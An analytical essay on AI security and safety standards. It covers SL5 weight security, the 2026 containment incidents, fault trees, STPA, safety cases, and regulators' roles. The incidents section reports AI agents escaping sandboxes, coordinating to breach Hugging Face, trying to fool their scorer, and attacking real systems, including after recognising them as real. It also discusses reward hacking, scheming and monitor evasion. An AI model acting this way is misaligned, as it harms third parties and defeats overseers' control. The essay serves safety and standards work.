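Much of SL5 is ordinary security at an unusually high standard. The task force wrote its requirements as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a general US catalogue of security measures. The related *SL5 Control Catalog* also starts from the rules that the US Defense Department sets for cloud companies that handle secret information. A security engineer from a bank or a defence contractor would recognise most of the measures, but frontier models strain several of them:

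| Threat | Established measure | Difficulty with a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights | Encrypt the file and restrict who can open it | Processors need to read the weights all the time, in many copies |
| An employee steals or leaks them | Vet staff, require two people's approval, keep logs | Researchers load and change weights as part of their daily work |
| Someone alters the model | Sign files so that any later change shows | A signature does not reveal hidden behaviour that came from poisoned training data |
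| A model leaves its test environment | Isolate the machine and block outgoing traffic | The model may look for flaws in the barrier and share them with other copies |

The first difficulty, and the hardest to avoid, is that a company has to spread a working model over a large cluster, whereas it can lock an unused file away. One defence is to cap how much data may leave the cluster. Suppose the model has a trillion one-byte parameters, so a full copy is one terabyte. If a million users each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the cap has to allow at least 200 megabytes a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the weights in 83 minutes.

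A cap on each group of machines works better. A group that holds one copy of the model and serves 1,000 users needs only 200 kilobytes a second, so stealing the weights would take 58 days unless the thief controlled many groups at once. But the cap would also prevent a training team from moving a whole checkpoint between clusters. A security engineer can calculate how long the theft would take but may not know how often the team has to make such a move. A builder, or an engineer who runs the cluster, could give the committee this information without having a vote.

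Companies may also neglect well-understood measures. *Security*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI published in May 2025, mentions that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that Anthropic began in April 2026. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with permanent access to weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its clusters by default. But by Anthropic's own account, the drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

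### The containment incidents of 2026

Between April and September 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems during tests or training. Most of the details below come from the developers' disclosures. The counts of agents (models that use software tools to work on tasks by themselves) come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

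| Where it happened | Date | Scale | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own hacking tests, leading to the Hugging Face breach | 8–13 July | About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack | Unknown software flaws, impossible tasks and unexpected coordination |
| Irregular's tests of Anthropic models | From April; disclosed 30 July | Six test runs, three organisations | Internet access left on by mistake |
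| Irregular's tests of Meta and OpenAI models | Disclosed in August | At least one outside organisation for each developer | The same mistake |
| UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 | Disclosed 4 August | A series of unauthorised actions | Deliberate internet access, which the model misused |
| An OpenAI training environment | 20 September | One research model with limited internet access | A configuration error |

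### Mistakes in setting up the tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and its contractor Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

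The three models behaved differently when there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that the internet it could see was simulated, then published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

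An ordinary security engineer could have written the missing requirement: before each run, the tester shall try to reach an outside address from every machine available to the model, and shall not start the run if any attempt succeeds. Reading transcripts afterwards would have been a poor substitute. An auditor who read 1,000 of Anthropic's runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

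Irregular had specialists, including its chief executive, Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report on model weights. The firm worked for all three affected developers, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor with several clients to notice weaknesses that the clients share, but here the weakness was the contractor they shared. A committee could address this by requiring the developer and the contractor to each check the connection separately.

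Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the clash of names to "human oversight". The firm usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and says the problem appeared in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the advanced simulations. It argues that monitoring is hard because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks the model is supposed to make. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most such incidents, but that this may not hold for stronger models.

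In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said that Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before selling its testing services. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that Irregular gave three explanations for the clash of names: it had missed the real domain in its checks, the domain was obscure, and new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Irregular proposed rechecking names before each run, among other remedies, but this would directly address only the last explanation. Woodward also objected that outsiders could not verify anything in the post. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, had named the model in its own incident, given the number and times of the events, and committed to an independent review. A government generalist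 could draft a reporting rule requiring that much from everyone.

Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers use it, so a complete ban, though simple to write, would rule those tests out. Anthropic now expects outside testers to work without internet access by default, and makes exceptions for its unreleased models only if it can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. It also wants testers to tell models not to use the internet, rather than that they have no access, and to confirm that every task is solvable. These last two rules depend on knowing how models react to false statements and impossible tasks, which evaluators can learn without training models.

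### When the agents worked together

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a test in which OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure how well its models could hack. The agents had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They found a way to leave one another messages there, and some then used a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet. By 13 July they had broken into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

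METR found more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board. Agents handed out assignments and avoided duplicating work, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Together, they reached milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone. A barrier that holds in a containment test using one agent at a time could therefore fail against hundreds of agents working together.

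OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for a standard because hiding the answers would not stop agents from looking for information about the scorer.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day the agents used a different flaw.

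Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach and failed to act on them. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, points to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but calls the episode a rare combination of events. The models were also running without the protections included in customers' versions.

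The critics have a good case that established practice would have helped. Many workloads used the same login for the shared service, which weakened the separation between agents. Any experienced incident responder could have written a rule against restarting tests until someone has explained an administrator-level break-in, and that rule would probably have kept the tests off for longer than two days.

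OpenAI's own responders decided on 27 June that the run could continue. Suspicious traffic is normal in a hacking test, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or realise how significant the agents' communication was. They needed to know what the model had learned in training to understand why notes in a software store mattered. An engineer with only conventional experience might have made the same decision.

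OpenAI has since begun monitoring models' reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its detection methods after it knew what to look for. A committee could still use its figures. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert, and OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the company has also asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation.

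### Causes in the training

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in how the model itself behaves). A month later it described them as both. Its models had apparently explained away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Requiring a sealed test environment would prevent such harm during testing, but the models would still have these tendencies after release.

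Anthropic suspects that faulty training tasks contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox (the sealed test environment) and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that rewards for cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused the real incidents.

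OpenAI found similar clues in its own records. In one training run for the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, attempts to probe forbidden systems became more frequent during training. Some attempts had earned rewards because they completed the task. Impossible tasks were also a factor in the tests. Of the 898 tasks in the set, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

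Experience building models is more useful for overseeing training environments than for network security. A safety engineer could require developers to remove impossible tasks, but someone who has run reinforcement learning would have a better idea of how many faulty tasks go unnoticed and how much work it takes to check for them. Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Some flawed environments still got through its review, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings.

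METR wants independent investigators to look for causes in training as well. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face breach had a narrower remit, which excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's planned fixes. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, mainly studying the week of 7 to 13 July. They had to rely heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

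METR still called the arrangement an excellent precedent, but a LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. METR's researchers understood enough to disagree with OpenAI about the agents' motives, so the restrictions on their work probably limited them more than any lack of experience building AI systems.

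### The September pause

On 20 September, after two months of security work, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access from inside an OpenAI training environment. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch had also failed. A committee could require developers to test their shutdown controls regularly, as operators of other dangerous machinery do.

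During its 11-day pause in training, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its new barriers. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in the company's settings, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

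Penetration testing follows the same principle, but a human team could not easily imitate hundreds of tireless agents that share what they find. A standard could require a developer to test the barrier with at least as many agents, and as much computing power, as it plans to use inside. Security engineers could write most of this requirement, with evaluators advising on how to get the agents to make a serious attempt. An outsider would also have to check that the developer had fixed any flaws. METR and Redwood, for example, found a flaw that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

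### What only security agencies know

Public research cannot fully describe an SL5 attacker because the definition includes "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art". Companies know about the attacks they have detected, and academics know what others have published or agreed to tell them. Intelligence and security agencies may also know which models a foreign service is trying to steal, which methods it keeps in reserve, which suppliers it has compromised and how it recruits insiders. They learn some of this by spying on the attackers and some by carrying out similar operations themselves.

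The committee would need very little intelligence about attackers. To choose between SL3 and SL4 for a class of model, it has to know whether a capable state is likely to try to steal the weights and whether the proposed measures would stop it. An agency could answer both questions without revealing how it knows. The US government's rules for cloud companies already work in a similar way, since anyone can read the catalogue of security measures without seeing the intelligence about the attackers those measures are meant to stop.

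Most members would have to take such an answer on trust. A member with a security clearance could question the agency, but could not explain a vote to the others if the reason was secret. The committee could ask an allied country's agency the same question, or ask an agency to attack a volunteer company and report only which defences failed. An intelligence agency may also want to leave some software flaws unfixed because it uses them itself.

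The agencies' special knowledge is about human attackers. The SL5 task force treats a misaligned model as a separate kind of insider threat, but its *Threat model* does not yet include measures specifically against one. The developers' logs contain the best evidence of how hundreds of agents behave when they find a way to communicate. The committee would have to get this evidence from the developers or from investigators with access to the logs.

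## Risk analysis and assurance

A company needs more than test scores and a security audit to decide whether to release a model. Somebody has to work out what could go wrong, how likely and how harmful it would be, and whether the precautions are enough. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight have done this for decades, and that experience is the best reason to include them on the committee. Their methods for finding dangers and setting out a safety argument apply fairly well to AI, but those that depend on known failure rates are much harder to use.

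### What the methods take in and give out

Many safety engineers use *hazard* more broadly than Nancy Leveson does, to mean any potential source of harm. They call the risk that remains after all precautions the *residual risk*. Both definitions come from *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases by researchers at the University of York.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
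|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A description of the system and its users, and records of past accidents | A list of hazards, with the action taken on each |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event, and the failure rate of each part | The combinations of failures that cause the event, and its probability |
| Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | The losses to avoid, and a map of who or what controls what | Actions that could be unsafe, and how each might come about |
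| Structured expert elicitation | Precise questions, and a panel of experts | Estimates, with a range for each |
| Quantified risk model | A scenario broken into steps, with an estimate for each step | The likely harm, as a range, with and without the AI model |
| Safety case | Results from the other methods, test results and design decisions | An argument that a reviewer can attack |

In a hazard analysis, a team works through a system and asks what could go wrong at each point. One common version, failure mode and effects analysis, lists the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but no systematic method.

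A fault tree starts from one bad event and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose the event is that a customer gets a working attack on a company network from a model. The model should refuse the request, and a separate filter should catch the answer if the model complies. If the model complies with 1 such request in 100 and the filter misses 1 harmful answer in 50, both fail for 1 request in 5,000.

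That multiplication assumes the two failures are independent. If the developer built the filter from the same model, wording that gets past one may also get past the other, and the true rate could be close to 1 in 100. Engineers also designed fault trees for parts that fail by accident, whereas an attacker keeps trying. At a rate of 1 in 5,000, someone who automates 5,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

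STPA comes from Leveson's work and does not need failure rates. The analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Next they map the controllers, which may be people, teams or programs, and the commands each one gives and the feedback it gets. For each command, they ask what happens if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Finally, they work out how each of those errors could arise.

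An STPA analysis done in May could have listed several failures in OpenAI's Hugging Face breach in advance, although someone would still have had to act on the list. Nobody gave the command to stop the test run when the June alert came, and the halt after July's administrator-level break-in was too short. STPA looks for both kinds of failure. It also looks for causes such as missing feedback, and a likely cause here was that incident leaders had no feedback about the agents' message board.

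Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. By Google's own estimate, finding the defects they identified earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The study was about keeping Google's services running, not about AI. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it cannot show that a risk is "below a stated level", as the invented clause requires.

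### Putting numbers on misuse

Where no failure rates exist, engineers ask experts for estimates. In a Delphi study, each expert answers alone, sees the others' answers and reasons, and then revises. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used this technique as part of a six-step method. The researchers chose attack scenarios, modeled each one, and estimated the risk without AI from threat intelligence and past cases. They then picked measurable signs of how much an AI model helps attackers, estimated the effect of that help on each step of the attack, and combined the estimates.

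A simplified version, with invented numbers, starts with 200 lone attackers who each try five break-ins a year. If 2 in 100 attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $500,000, the yearly damage is

200 × 5 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $10 million.

Suppose an AI model doubles the success rate to 4 in 100 and saves enough time for each attacker to make ten attempts instead of five. The damage rises to $40 million. An estimate based only on the success rate would have been $20 million, so the committee should also ask about time saved.

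The result is only as accurate as the estimates. If the experts think a success could cost from $100,000 to $2 million, the total with the AI model ranges from $8 million to $160 million. The researchers accounted for this uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges and reports the spread of the results.

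The cybersecurity study relied on few experts. Nine took part in its Delphi study, which covered one scenario. The researchers also tried language models as estimators, and one expert checked those values for implausible ones. A companion method paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), acknowledges that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, which makes the risk models hard to check against events. A committee could use such a risk model to see which assumptions matter most, but would be unwise to put the final dollar figure into a standard.

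### A short safety case for cyber misuse

Britain's nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. A common way to write one separates claims, arguments and evidence, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a fact that people can trust, and an argument is the rule that gets from one to the other. Here is an invented top claim about an imaginary model:

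> For six months after release, customers' access to the model through the developer's own service will not raise a lone attacker's chance of breaking into a small company's network by more than five percentage points.

Five sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What a safety engineer could write alone | What needs facts about the model or the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The developer has found the main ways the model could help such an attacker | Hazard log, STPA, records of real attacks | The method and much of the log | What the model can do that existing tools can't |
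| B. Without safeguards, the model would raise the attacker's chance from 2 to 12 per cent | A trial in which people attack test networks with and without the model | The size and design of the trial, with a statistician's help | All the results, and whether the testers brought out the model's full ability |
| C. The safeguards stop at least 60 per cent of attackers from getting that help | Attempts by hired testers to get round the refusals and filters | The definition of "stop", and a check for shared weaknesses | How the safeguards work and how often they fail |
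| D. Attackers can't avoid the safeguards by stealing the weights | A security audit | The link between theft and the top claim | The audit itself, which needs a security engineer |
| E. If the developer is wrong about any of this, it will notice and cut off access quickly | Monitoring records and drills | Response times, lines of authority and drills | Which kinds of misuse the monitors can detect |

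The main argument is that the increase remaining after safeguards is within the limit. The model would add 10 percentage points without safeguards, and 40 per cent of attackers get past them, so the remaining increase is 10 × 0.4 = 4 points.

Sub-claim B is less certain than it appears. If the trial had 100 people in each group, the 95 per cent interval for the increase would run from roughly 3 to 17 points. At 17 points, the remaining increase would be 6.8 points, and the top claim would be false. A larger trial could narrow the interval enough to rule this out, if the developer could recruit enough participants.

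Sub-claim C is the weakest link. Suppose the hired testers found that the safeguards block 90 per cent of harmful requests. That sounds much better than 60 per cent, but the sub-claim is about attackers, and an attacker can reword a request. If each of ten attempts has a separate 10 per cent chance, the attacker gets through 65 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

The model would then add 6.5 points, which exceeds the limit. Suspending an account after three blocked requests would reduce this to 2.7 points, unless the attacker opens new accounts.

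A safety engineer could spot the gap between requests and attackers without having seen the model. To resolve it, the engineer would need to know whether rewording gives an attacker a fresh chance each time, how quickly the company suspends accounts and how easily people open new ones. An evaluator could test the first, and the company has records of the others. None of this requires someone who has trained a frontier model, though sub-claim B might need a builder if the test involved further training.

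### What outside reviewers managed alone

A review of a real safety case shows a similar division. Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that this model lacked at least one. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outsiders reviewed this argument, each spending about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

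The reviewers found several problems from the published text alone. It did not define "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth, giving examples of great damage that involved none. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold, but the damage from the CrowdStrike update exceeds it, which is enough to weaken the claim.

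The reviewers could not establish what the argument covered without more help from DeepMind. It was unclear from the text whether "the model" included its tools, memory and guardrails. The argument applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not given the reviewers a hazard analysis or risk estimates, and they could not tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on the release or had written it only as research. If it was only research, some of the gaps matter less.

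A rule could require a company to disclose these facts about its plans and systems. The reviewers' recommendations would make a reasonable first draft of that rule, under which the developer would hand over descriptions of the system and of where people will use it, the hazard analysis, and a statement of how long the safety case remains valid.

### How the companies' own frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in AI risk, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, December 2025). They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and gave wording such as "may consider" a lower score than a firm commitment.

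Anthropic came top with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best provision from any of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

| Area | Example of a criterion | Median | Highest score | Score from copying the best provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
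| Risk identification | Does the company look for kinds of risk nobody has listed yet? | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Does it state how much risk it will accept? | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Does it show that its safeguards are good enough? | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Does a senior executive have the job of managing risk? | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

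Stelling and colleagues suggest that the areas differ because some methods are easier to borrow from other industries. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company without them has failed to adopt an existing practice. Methods for analysing the risk of frontier AI may still have to be invented.

That explanation only partly fits the details. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm would be acceptable. A company could set that limit without new science, even if proving that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 a year may require it. Promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports requires no technical advance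 either, yet all 12 companies scored zero on that.

The scores are based on documents, so a company with good practices but a vague framework scores poorly. They reflect whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. Three of the researchers had helped write the risk management framework from which they took the criteria, and SaferAI had contributed to the G42 framework, which came third. The researchers scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

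The Oxford comparison of October 2025, by Ziosi and colleagues, examined five companies' frameworks step by step without scoring them. For instance, Meta and Anthropic use comparisons with other models to decide what to test, but it is unclear whether they systematically evaluate what the differences between models could do, as a medical device maker must when it reuses the risk analysis of a similar device. Some companies run a quick test first and a deeper one only if the quick one gives a warning, a practice that general risk standards rarely mention. SaferAI staff worked on this study too, so it is not fully independent confirmation of the scores.

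### Do the methods transfer?

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the practice. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and the bird-strike test is only one of many checks. AI developers, by contrast, tend to use safety cases to argue at release that testers found nothing dangerous.

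They also find faults in how AI researchers build the arguments. In a template from the UK AI Security Institute for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability, one claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This matters because people can draw the wrong conclusion from sound evidence. In the worked example, the 90 per cent figure was sound evidence about requests, and the error was in drawing a conclusion about attackers from it.

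If a committee accepted this criticism, it would have a greater need for builders. In a safety case that covers a model's whole life, the developer has to explain what it left out of the training data, what the graders rewarded and why it chose one training method over another. A safety engineer knows to ask for that, but would need someone who has trained models to judge the answers.

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argue that traditional safety cases can't simply be transferred to language models, because they rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Nobody specifies a language model's behaviour line by line, and its developers discover many of its abilities after training. Often there is no correct answer to test against, so evaluators can only compare the model with whatever people used before. A supplier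 may also change a model without telling the companies that build products on it.

Aviation's best-known safety target requires aircraft makers to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, which is impractical to test directly, so engineers measure how often individual pumps, sensors and computers fail, check whether they could fail together, and combine the rates in a fault tree. A language model has no comparable parts whose failure rates engineers could combine this way. If testers could only run the whole model, they would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a billion trials. The result would still apply only to the kinds of request they had tried.

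The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods may not work well for frontier AI, and that such models are probably too complex for mathematical proof. Lee and colleagues keep the safety case and offer new templates for it, including one for systems that change after release. But their example is a government system for assessing tenders, which gives little indication of how the approach would work for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

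In reply to the objection about design, Mylius argues that STPA can treat the model as one component whose inner workings nobody understands, and analyse the people, filters and monitors around it. That works for sub-claim E, about monitoring and cutting off access, but helps much less with sub-claim B, which depends on what the model itself can do.

A safety engineer could answer the objection about stability by giving each safety case an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it sooner. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument asked for both. They also pointed out that awareness of its situation and some of the skills needed for stealth make a model more useful, so the developer is working to add the abilities whose absence the safety case relies on. Aircraft makers do not normally work against their own safety cases in this way. A standard could require a new safety case whenever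 a model exceeds a stated score on tests of those abilities.

The failure rates have no such easy substitute. Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But those rates were measured in tests, and a model that recognises tests may scheme more often outside them. The consequences of scheming also vary too much for one percentage to describe them. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a release carried a tiny chance of human extinction, the usual calculation of probability and severity would give an apparently infinite risk.

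An auditor without a failure rate can still apply the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". It requires the company to keep adding precautions until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety. The company must list the precautions it rejected and explain why, which gives the auditor something to check. The principle does not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable to anyone else, which is a public decision.

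### Whether anyone understands the document

A safety case can also be complete and still fail to inform the person who signs it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think this is becoming more likely because companies work under time pressure and AI can write a document that reads well even if nobody has thought it through. Writing a good safety case used to require understanding the system. Mylius, on the other hand, sees it as an advantage of STPA that language models could do more of the analysis.

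Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker write a personal statement claiming to understand enough to decide. To support that claim, the decision-maker would have to explain the system and the argument for its safety, reason about them, predict the effects of changes, and challenge and revise the argument. They would also list what they do not understand and state whether it matters. For the worked safety case, an examiner might ask what would happen if the company stopped suspending accounts. Someone who understood the argument would answer that the added risk could rise from 2.7 to 6.5 points for an attacker who tries ten times.

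The idea could apply to members of a standards committee as well as to executives, and it fits Collins's finding that people can judge work they could not do themselves. But so far it is only a proposal. The researchers applied it to an imaginary robot company that wants to use an AI coding agent and to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They designed questions for decision-makers but have not yet tested whether the questions work.

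They found that the robot company would need a safety case for the AI model to include in its own safety case, much as an aircraft maker needs data from its engine supplier. Frontier developers do not currently provide one. A standard could require developers to provide one and to give notice of any change that affects it.

### From spacecraft to AI standards

James Gealy has moved from one of these fields to the other. He spent 15 years as an electrical engineer in spacecraft testing and operations at Northrop Grumman and Airbus, according to Z/Yen's podcast announcement, *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). He now leads SaferAI's standards work. He edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarks and adversarial testing of language models, and co-edits the European standard on AI risk management. He also leads a preliminary ISO/IEC project on the safety of AI models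 and systems, and co-wrote the Oxford comparison.

Gealy's career shows that standards bodies will trust a former spacecraft engineer with documents about AI, including one on evaluation, which is outside a safety engineer's usual work. It is weak evidence that his spacecraft experience prepared him for that work. He has since worked on several AI standards projects alongside colleagues who model AI risk, and may have learned what he needed there. An editor also has other experts to correct the draft. His case may not be typical, since podcasts rarely interview engineers who tried the same move and gave up. His career also does not show whether he could judge a clause about reinforcement learning.

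A committee could get better evidence from a small experiment. It could give a flawed safety case, such as the one about the lone attacker, to 20 safety engineers and 20 people who build or evaluate models, and count how many in each group notice that blocking 90 per cent of requests does not stop 90 per cent of attackers.

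## What government generalists can decide

Government generalists on a standards committee need no training in AI to decide how much risk is tolerable, write rules that will survive a lawsuit, treat the companies under those rules fairly, or make testers prove their competence. But they depend on specialists for the facts, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed that this dependence can go badly wrong, even for a regulator with its own engineers.

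### Drafting, procedure and accreditation

A technical expert might write, "The developer shall cooperate fully with outside evaluators," but a company could stall for months without clearly breaking that rule. An experienced official would write a rule that an auditor can check by comparing dates, something closer to "Within ten working days of a written request, the developer shall give the evaluator access to the model version named in the request, or state in writing which exemption it relies on."

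Officials also know where a rule gets its legal force. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the US cybersecurity agency CISA 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian government agencies. CISA issued one in eight days, and Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls it the clearest enforceable measure of its kind to follow the order. The same order could create only a voluntary review of frontier models. The online law forum Just Security points out that a compulsory review would have needed a basis in existing law or a new law from Congress. Without officials to advise on legal authority, a committee of engineers could write an excellent requirement that no court would enforce.

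Government generalists also routinely run consultations. A US federal agency must normally publish a draft of a binding rule and answer the significant comments, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency doesn't. This forces the drafters to explain their reasons in writing, which AI companies often failed to do for the thresholds in their own frameworks.

Officials have long supervised laboratories whose work they could not repeat. Accreditation bodies check testing laboratories against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and bring in technical assessors when needed. In proficiency testing, the organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and compares their results with a known answer. For AI evaluators, the sample could be one of the models researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A specialist would have to prepare the model,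 but an official could see which evaluators found the ability.

### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, first published its view of tolerable risk in 1988, in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, had recommended this. HSE invited comments on the document, revised it in 1992, and extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

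HSE uses two limits. It normally treats a risk above the upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and a risk below the lower limit as broadly acceptable. A company may run a risk between the two if it has made that risk as low as reasonably practicable.

| What HSE is judging | Upper limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's chance of being killed in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
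| The same chance for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The yearly chance of a single accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | No figure |

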